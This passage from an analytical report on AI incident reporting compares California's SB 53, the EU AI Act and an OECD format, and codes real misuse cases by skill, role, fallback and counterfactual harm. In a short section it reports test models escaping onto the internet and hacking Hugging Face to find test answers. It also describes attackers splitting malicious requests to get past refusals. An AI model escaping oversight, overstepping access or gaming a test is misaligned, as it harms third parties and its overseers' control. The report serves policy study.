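A second exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". SB 53 doesn't define "materially", but it is probably a lower bar than the "but for" test, because a contribution can be substantial even if something else would have been enough. Of the 30 successful attacks in the earlier example, only 5 needed this particular model, but it could have contributed materially to all 30. On that reading, a company can't avoid reporting just because a rival's model would have done the same job. But nobody can say in advance how small a contribution has to be before it stops being material.

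The California Legislature's analysis lists the public-information exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill. Other changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

### A hack that nobody had to report

None of the misuse cases described so far comes close to SB 53's threshold for harm, but an accident has already raised the question of what meets it. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article from the local news site Mission Local, quotes a state official, Jonathan Snow, as saying that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

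SB 53 lists cyberattacks carried out without human oversight, but this one did too little damage to qualify. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, concluded that three of the four categories didn't apply and that it was unclear whether the fourth, on deceiving the developer, did. It also called the threshold exceptionally high for a reporting requirement that imposes little burden.

OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But because disclosure was voluntary, the state depended on what the company chose to share. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents under its law against unfair business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with redacted messages, blog posts and other public information (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

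Two days later, the state recommended expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendation is not yet law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also argues that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

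New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws with incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), a White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing a process. That process could eventually matter in California, because SB 53 lets a developer follow a federal standard instead if the Office of Emergency Services has designated it as equivalent or stricter.

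### The EU's "directly or indirectly"

The EU's AI Act requires much less harm and accepts a looser causal link. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes its definition of a *serious incident*, which covers any incident or malfunction involving an AI system if it "directly or indirectly" results in one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
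- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough. The definition has no exception for public information, and it makes no reference to the actor's skill or alternatives.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies this definition to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must report an incident once they have established a causal link between it and their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning about the incident. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on what counts. Hunton, another law firm, lists some of the guidance's examples of an incident or malfunction: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. These are all system failures, but a chatbot used for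 fraud may be working perfectly. The word "incident" is broad enough to include misuse, but these examples don't help a company decide when misuse counts as one.

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for many high-risk AI systems, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so reporting under it should in practice start on those dates too, rather than on 2 August 2026, the date given in older guides.

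Misuse of a general-purpose chatbot is more likely to fall under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

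The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines for reporting. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. The report should include the chain of events, the outputs that contributed and any failure of the safeguards. A safeguards team could use those details even if nobody established whether the model was essential to the harm.

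### A voluntary format

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out a reporting format with 29 criteria that governments can adapt to their own laws. It is separate from the OECD's news-based monitor. The criteria most relevant to misuse cover the date and description of the event, the type and severity of harm, the people affected, the economic sector, the model, and the system's task and level of automation.

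The fields for task and automation would help an analyst distinguish an agent that ran an attack from a chatbot that translated an email. The form has no dedicated field for the actor's skill or fallback. SB 53 requires a much shorter form, with the date, a plain description, whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and why the incident qualifies. A company would have to include any reasoning about cause in that last answer.

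| Rule | Uplift or substitution | Actor | Was the model essential? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, for misuse | Substitution only, through the public-information exclusion | Only whether a person oversaw the model, and only for some conduct | No, but it must contribute materially | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
| EU Article 73 | No | No | No, an indirect link is enough | One death or other serious harm |
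| EU code of practice | No | No | No, a suspected link is enough | One death or other serious harm, or a serious security breach |
| OECD framework | No | No | No | Type and severity, with no duty to report |

### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, before any of these duties applied, a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He took his own life, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had consulted ChatGPT while planning the explosion. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

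Both statements can be true. The police statement is evidence that the man used AI, while OpenAI argues that he could have got the same information elsewhere. Neither statement establishes what he would have done without ChatGPT. He was a serving soldier in the US Army's special forces, so he may have needed little help, but his job alone doesn't show what he knew about explosives.

Leaving aside the amount of harm, the answer depends on which causal test an official applies:

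| Test | Would the case qualify? |
|---|---|
| The man used AI | Yes |
| AI led to the harm, directly or indirectly | Possibly, if he acted on the answers |
| AI contributed materially | Uncertain without knowing which answers he used |
| The information was not public elsewhere | No, if OpenAI is right |
| He would have failed, or not tried, without AI | Unknown |
| He needed ChatGPT in particular | Unlikely, if the information was easy to find |

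SB 53 would have excluded the case whatever the answer, because seven minor injuries are far below its threshold. Even if the explosion had killed 60 people, the law would have excluded it because a person carried out the attack with a device that was not one of the listed kinds of weapon. The public-information exclusion would decide only a different kind of case, such as a chemical attack that seriously injured 60 people after a frontier model gave expert-level help. The developer might then not have to report the attack if it showed that a textbook contained much the same information.

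The EU's definition is easier to meet, but it might not have covered the case either, because minor injuries may not amount to serious harm to health. If the same explosion had killed a passer-by in Europe, the provider of a covered model would have had to consider whether the model's answers had indirectly led to the death. The provider could not have relied on an exemption for public information.

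### Broad and narrow triggers

The earlier example shows how much the number of reports depends on the trigger. Out of 100 attempts with one company's model, each with a 0.30 chance of success:

| What triggers a report | Reports |
|---|---|
| Any attempt that uses the model | 100 |
| Harm from an attempt that used the model | 30 |
| Harm that would not have happened without AI | 20 |
| Harm that would not have happened without this model | 5 |

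A company may have the information it needs to apply the first two triggers. It can often find out within 15 days that an attacker used its model, but it can't tell which 5 of the 30 successes needed the model. A rule that depends on identifying those 5 requires information the company will probably never get, and it allows the company not to report whenever it is unsure.

Broad triggers also give earlier warning. The 70 failed attempts may reveal a method that will work next year with a better model. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incidents to include events that caused harm and events that could have. The European Commission lists early detection of risks among the aims of Article 73, but officials who hear only about deaths and other serious harm will learn of some risks late.

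The main argument for a narrow trigger is that someone has to read the reports. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every report developers submit. If each report took four hours, reviewing one for each of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study would take 3,328 hours, or roughly two people working for a year. A state could easily afford that, but those were only some of one company's banned accounts. If companies had to report every refused request for malware and sent 200,000 reports a year, the office would need more than 400 reviewers, and the few urgent reports would be easy to miss. Under such a duty, the government would also receive many conversations from people who had done nothing wrong, such as researchers whose biology questions a classifier had blocked.

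A narrow trigger can also clarify who is responsible for reporting. The FortiGate intruders used at least two AI services, so a broad rule could require each provider to report the same campaign, and officials would have to match the reports. A rule that applied only to the provider whose model was essential would avoid duplicates, but quite possibly neither provider would then report the campaign.

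Much of this conflict comes from using the same test to decide whether a company must report a harm and whether it is liable for it. A law could require a short report whenever a company reasonably suspects that its model contributed to a death, a serious injury or a major break-in, and leave questions about uplift and fallback for a later report. SB 53 already lets developers amend their reports. Courts and regulators could still apply a stricter causal test before holding anyone liable, since they would have more time and evidence. Companies would have less reason to fear filing the first report if it were not an admission of fault. According to act legal, the Commission already treats reports on general-purpose models this way.

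## The cases compared, field by field

A company's later report on uplift and fallback would need an agreed set of fields. One way to choose them is to code real cases and see which fields an investigator can fill in. The table below covers 17 of the operations already described. It leaves out PromptLock, which was a research prototype and not a misuse attempt.

The entries follow a few rules:

- *How far it got* is the furthest stage: the model refused, the model assisted, the actor deployed the result on real people or systems, or harm followed.
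- *Evidence* of AI use is strong if it comes from a provider's logs or the actor's own files, and weak if someone merely asserts it.
- *Skill* means the actor's skill and resources without AI.
- *Role* is advice (including editing), building (making software or documents for later use), carrying out (performing steps of the operation) or orchestration. If AI had several roles, the table gives the one furthest along that list.
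- *Realised harm* means reach in the propaganda cases, because nobody measured their effects on opinion.
- "Probably" marks an inference from indirect evidence, and "unknown" means that the evidence doesn't favour any answer.

| Case | How far it got | Evidence | Skill | Role | Gain | Fallback | Realised harm | Counterfactual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate break-ins | Harm done | Strong | Low to medium | Building | Probably both | Another AI service | Over 600 firewalls breached | Unknown |
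| GTG-1002 | Harm done | Strong | High | Orchestration | Probably substitution | Unknown | A handful of organisations breached | Unknown |
| Hacktivist | Harm done | Strong | Unknown | Orchestration | Unknown | Probably another model | At least 14 organisations breached | Unknown |
| Changsha group | Harm done | Strong | Probably medium | Orchestration | Unknown | Unknown | Data or access from three organisations | Unknown |
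| Russian espionage | Harm done | Strong | Probably high | Carrying out | Probably substitution | Probably own staff | Email from at least eight organisations | Unknown |
| Dating apps | Harm done | Strong | Unknown | Carrying out | Unknown | Other models, staff | At least 25,000 people deceived | 1,800 to 12,500 people |
| Takaichi campaign | Refused, deployed anyway | Strong | Probably high | Advice | Probably substitution | Unknown | Almost no reach | Near zero |
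| French article network | Deployed | Strong | Unknown | Carrying out | Unknown | Unknown | Little reach | Near zero |
| Central African radio | Deployed | Strong | Probably high | Building | Unknown | Unknown | Radio audience | Unknown |
| Dark Clark | Deployed | Strong | Unknown | Building | Unknown | Unknown | Wide reach, partly unproven | Unknown |
| Chikungunya research | Refused, later assisted | Strong | High | Advice | Unknown | Another company's model | None known | Unknown |
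| Bird flu research | Assisted | Strong | High | Advice | Probably substitution | Unknown | None known | Unknown |
| Smallpox-family application | Assisted | Strong | High | Building | Probably substitution | Unknown | None known | Unknown |
| Venom research | Assisted | Strong | High | Building | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Unknown |
| Toxin research | Assisted | Strong | High | Building | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Unknown |
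| Las Vegas explosion | Harm done | Strong | Unknown | Advice | Unknown | Probably public sources | Seven minor injuries to others | Unknown |
| Canadian government breach | Harm done | Weak | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4,600 people and organisations affected | Unknown |

Of the table's 136 entries, 43 are "unknown". The gain, fallback and counterfactual harm fields contain 36 of these, although they have only 51 entries between them. Investigators can usually establish what AI did in an operation, but much less often what difference it made.

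Even these figures overstate how much is usually known, because in 14 of the 17 cases the details come from the company whose model the actor used, and that company had the logs. The record of the Canadian breach comes from a database built on news reports, and five of its eight entries are unknown. Most records would probably look more like this one.

Antoniuk reports that employees in Latin America did much of the original research that Dark Clark's front organisation published, without knowing that they worked for Russians. The operators therefore had people who could write, but these employees were a poor fallback for ChatGPT. The operators mostly used it for reports to their own superiors, and the employees could hardly have taken over that job without learning who those superiors were.

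### Three estimates of counterfactual harm

Only three cases have an entry other than "unknown" for counterfactual harm. The Takaichi campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help, so removing ChatGPT would have changed almost nothing. The French network had such a small audience that removing Claude could not have prevented much harm, whatever the company used instead. The estimate for the French network relies on hindsight, since Anthropic closed the account before the network could build a following.

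The range for the dating apps depends on how long the studio would have needed to move its personas to another model. The studio reached about 25,000 people in 14 days, or roughly 1,800 a day. If the move took one day to one week, cutting off its access to Claude would have spared 1,800 to 12,500 people. A short delay is plausible because the studio already used other companies' models, and because the platform operator in the chikungunya case was back on Claude within days of a ban. If the studio then worked faster to make up for lost time, the figure would be lower.

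### Which fields change a decision

A field is worth filling in if a different answer would lead someone to act differently. The test is to change one entry in one case, keep the rest the same, and check whether any decision about safeguards, access, defence or reporting would change.

| Field | A different answer | What would change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far it got | ChatGPT helps to plan the Takaichi campaign | Safeguards: OpenAI has a failure to fix | Split in two |
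| Evidence | A provider finds logs of the Canadian breach | Safeguards: it has accounts to close | Keep |
| Skill | The FortiGate intruders are experts | Access: keeping beginners away from coding tools would not have stopped them | Keep |
| Role | An agent chooses the Russian group's targets and steps | Defence: staff have less time to respond | Keep, with fewer values |
| Gain | Claude gives the dating-app studio uplift, not substitution | Nothing, if the number of extra victims is the same | Merge with counterfactual harm |
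| Fallback | The studio has no other model | Safeguards: one company's ban is enough | Keep |
| Realised harm | An explosion like the one in Las Vegas kills a passer-by in Europe | Reporting: the EU's duty may apply | Keep |
| Counterfactual harm | Claude clearly raises the risk from the bird flu research | Access: only verified users get such help | Keep, as a range |

"How far it got" should be split into two fields, one for how the model responded and one for how far the operation went, because an operation can continue after a refusal. The Takaichi campaign went ahead after a refusal. In the Central African case, Anthropic reports, Claude refused to name real people as militants. The operator had wanted security forces to act against them, and attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. An actor linked to Iran made ten openly malicious requests for every one that Claude granted,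 but had more success after dividing the work into harmless-looking pieces.

AI's role matters partly because it determines what a ban can stop. Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The platform ran on the service's own computers with local models, so closing the consultant's account stopped further design work but not the surveillance. Banning the dating-app studio, however, could stop its AI personas from operating until the studio regained access to a model. An actor keeps both the advice and the software that a model has already supplied, so "advice" and "building" can share the value "preparation". A safeguards team could still use a short description of the task to learn which requests to look for.

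Distinguishing uplift from substitution helps explain a case, but the label doesn't change what anyone should do. If Claude enables a fraud to reach 10,000 more people, they are harmed equally whether the fraudsters lacked the ability to reach them or only the money to hire staff. The possibility of hiring staff belongs under fallback. It would be more useful to estimate the extra harm both against a world without AI, for a group of companies that might all refuse a request, and against the actor's fallback, for a company acting alone.

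Whether a taxonomy needs to distinguish actors by skill is less clear. Anthropic argues that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk from low-risk actors. That could justify ignoring skill when choosing which account to investigate next. But a developer deciding on access to a new tool would still need to know whether it would help beginners more than experts.

The fallback field should also distinguish a model that replaces the original from one that supplements it, since, as OpenAI notes, threat actors may use different models at different points in their work.

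Other measures from earlier sections fail the test completely. Nobody would respond differently to GTG-1002 if Claude had done 70% of the work instead of 80 to 90%. The number of techniques an account used and its total risk score also fail, because accounts that need different responses can have the same count or score.

Coding the cases also shows that the taxonomy needs a field for how the actor reached the model. The hacktivist used stolen API keys, so the hacktivist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners. Closing those accounts would have cut off the victims of the theft. The better response is to warn the owners and replace the keys.

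### What subject labels hide

Most databases would file the FortiGate break-ins and the Russian espionage operation under "cyber". Closing management pages and requiring a second proof of identity would have stopped many of the FortiGate attacks but done little against some of the Russian group's methods. The group reached travelling officials through hotel Wi-Fi and abused the genuine sign-in process for cloud email. Some of its malware also stopped victims' computers from receiving security updates.

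A foreign ministry facing the Russian group would need to watch for unusual sign-ins and for suspicious behaviour by programs its security software doesn't recognise, and to protect staff outside its own network. The right response from a model provider also differs between the two cases. Limiting what unskilled users can do with a coding tool might have kept the FortiGate intruders from building their tools, but it would mainly have slowed a state group with its own programmers.

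The dating apps and the smallpox-family funding application are unrelated in subject, but they call for some of the same action because both users reached Claude through resellers. Anthropic traced logins for the funding application to proxies that a banned network of accounts had also used, and found that the reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers. If a provider bans only the scientist or the app studio, the reseller can supply them with another account, so the provider has to find the reseller's whole network and check who is behind new accounts.

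These networks also serve other kinds of customers. Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and found that some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used were also relaying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A team that handled only fraud, only biology or only copying would see just part of the traffic and might miss the common supplier.

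Subject labels are useful for finding the right expert, since a virologist should read the application and a fraud investigator should look at the apps, but they are a poor way to decide what to do next.

### Checking that coders agree

If two people code the same case differently, any statistics from the database will depend on who did the coding. The usual check is to have two coders work separately, from the same sources and the same written definitions, and compare their answers field by field. Each coder should also quote the passage behind each answer, so that they can tell whether they disagree about the facts or about the definition.

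The percentage of matching answers is misleading, because coders sometimes agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether AI orchestrated the operation in each of 100 records, and each answers "yes" for half of them. If they chose at random, they would both say "yes" in about 25 records and both say "no" in about 25 others, for about 50 matches. If they agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, which means they achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

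The correction is especially important for fields where most answers are "unknown". If two coders each enter "unknown" for 90 of 100 records and some other answer for ten, they would agree on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Agreement on 86 sounds excellent, but kappa would be only (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Both coders find that the evidence is usually missing, but they rarely agree on which records have it.

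Allmendinger and colleagues published kappa figures for their study of AI incidents, in which language models did most of the coding. Claude Opus 5.5 was the main coder. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents in three separate runs, and a person checked the main coder's work on 100 incidents.

| What they compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Larger model and a person, all labels | 0.92 |
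| Two models, type of risk | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Two models, who suffered the harm | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Two models, where the harm arose | 0.73 to 0.80 |
| Two models, who provided the AI system | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Two models, who deployed it | 0.66 to 0.84 |

These results are good and suggest that models can do much of the routine coding. The deployer label, which is the closest to the threat actor in a misuse case, had the lowest figure and varied most between runs. The check against a person is more reassuring than the comparison between the two models, because they come from the same company and may share mistakes that comparing them can't reveal.

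Allmendinger and colleagues didn't code skill, fallback or counterfactual harm, and coders would probably agree less on those fields. A news article usually makes clear what kind of harm occurred but rarely explains what the actor would have done without the model, so coders have to make their own assumptions. For GTG-1002, one coder might assume the actor would have hired a team of hackers, while another might assume it would have used a slightly worse model.

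Coders can also agree for a bad reason. Two people who read Anthropic's phrase "primarily clerical" will probably both enter "substitution" for the bird flu research, and their high kappa would show only that both believed Anthropic. One of them should code from the description of the tasks, without seeing the company's conclusion.

Basic kappa needs categories, so it doesn't suit ranges. Coders can check how often their ranges overlap, but they should also compare the widths, since a range covering every possible value overlaps with any other. If coders keep disagreeing about a field, it can stay in the record as a reasoned note, but nobody should publish totals from it.

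### Are the counterfactuals just guesswork?

This objection is right for most of the cases in the table. An investigator who filled in all 17 entries for counterfactual harm would have invented most of them. But a provider that bans an actor, or decides that a safeguard isn't worth the trouble, is already acting on some belief about what the actor would do next. If the provider writes down that belief and the reasons for it, someone else can at least challenge it.

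The record also needs a rule for when to give no estimate. Mengesha and colleagues propose one for trends in AI harm. They prefer a direct measurement, then a combination of partial sources, then a range from experts. If the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, they give no estimate and treat the lack of one as a finding. Under this rule, the record would keep the range for the dating apps, whose top is about seven times its bottom, but would give no estimate for a severe human-caused outbreak, because even the middle half of the first forecasts covered a 200-fold range.

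Some cases also show an actor's fallback. Anthropic watched employees of the Chinese company Zhipu try to copy hacking abilities from Claude Fable and give up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's model, which they judged less well protected. In another case, OpenAI told Anthropic about a propaganda operator in Kenya who had returned to OpenAI's platform, and Anthropic found the same operation on Claude.

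Comparisons within a case can help too. OpenAI found that a Russian operation had generated seven posts from a single prompt, and that six different X accounts had published six of them. One post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. Because the same prompt produced both posts, the difference in audience probably explains most of the gap, and better AI writing would probably have added little to the smaller account's reach.

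These estimates improve with time. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that fields which are hard to assess when someone first reports an incident could be optional or completed in a follow-up. Counterfactual harm is a natural candidate, because six months later an investigator may be able to see whether the fake accounts kept posting or the malware kept changing.

### Would detailed records help attackers?

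Most of the fields carry little risk, because they describe what kind of help an actor got, not how to get it. An entry such as "AI built the tools" is no use to a hacker. Attackers can also get instruction elsewhere. One of the influence operators that Anthropic banned was preparing a course on the workflow, and a Chinese state security bureau had written a manual on using AI for surveillance.

The fallback field is the most sensitive. An entry naming a model that answered what Claude had refused would show people with bad intentions which model to use. The public record could use "another company's model" and keep the name in a restricted version, which the other company needs to see so that it can fix the problem.

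Anthropic already shares information at several levels of detail. It published a sample of the French network's roughly 70 fake news sites and made the full list available separately. In the biology cases, it withheld the exact agents and techniques from the public. A common format could make these levels explicit by giving everyone the coded fields, defenders the traces of an attack, and a few reviewers the full transcripts under confidentiality rules.

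Withholding information has drawbacks, as became clear in the argument over GTG-1002, so a company should give a reason for each thing it withholds and set a date to reconsider. Traces of a server that attackers have abandoned may be safe to publish within months, but a method for making a virus more dangerous may never be safe to publish.

### Will providers grade their own products kindly?

A provider has reasons both to underestimate and to overestimate uplift. A low estimate makes its safeguards look adequate and may reduce its legal exposure, while a high one makes its model look powerful and could support its case for rules that burden competitors. Readers can't correct for the bias without knowing which motive was stronger.

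Providers sometimes publish unflattering results. Anthropic admits that Claude refused a request connected with suppressing dissent in China, then complied when the user tried again, producing guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. This is some evidence of candour, but outsiders still don't know what the company left out.

Independent investigators have confirmed parts of some cases. The project All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that led to the Central African operation and confirmed the identities of the people involved. Microsoft described the Russian group's hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. These checks support the account of who did what, but they don't test how much Claude helped.

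To check the company's coding, outside reviewers would have to code a sample of cases directly from the logs before seeing the company's answers. If they recoded 100 randomly chosen records and changed the estimate of AI's contribution in ten, the company's error rate would probably be between about 6% and 17%. If the company's mistakes were equally likely to be too high or too low, nine or more of the ten corrections would be upward in only about one in 100 such reviews, so that result would be good evidence that the company was playing down its model's role.

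The reviewers should choose the sample from all the accounts the company investigated, not just those it banned or wrote about. Otherwise a lenient company could improve its grades by deciding that its most embarrassing cases weren't misuse.
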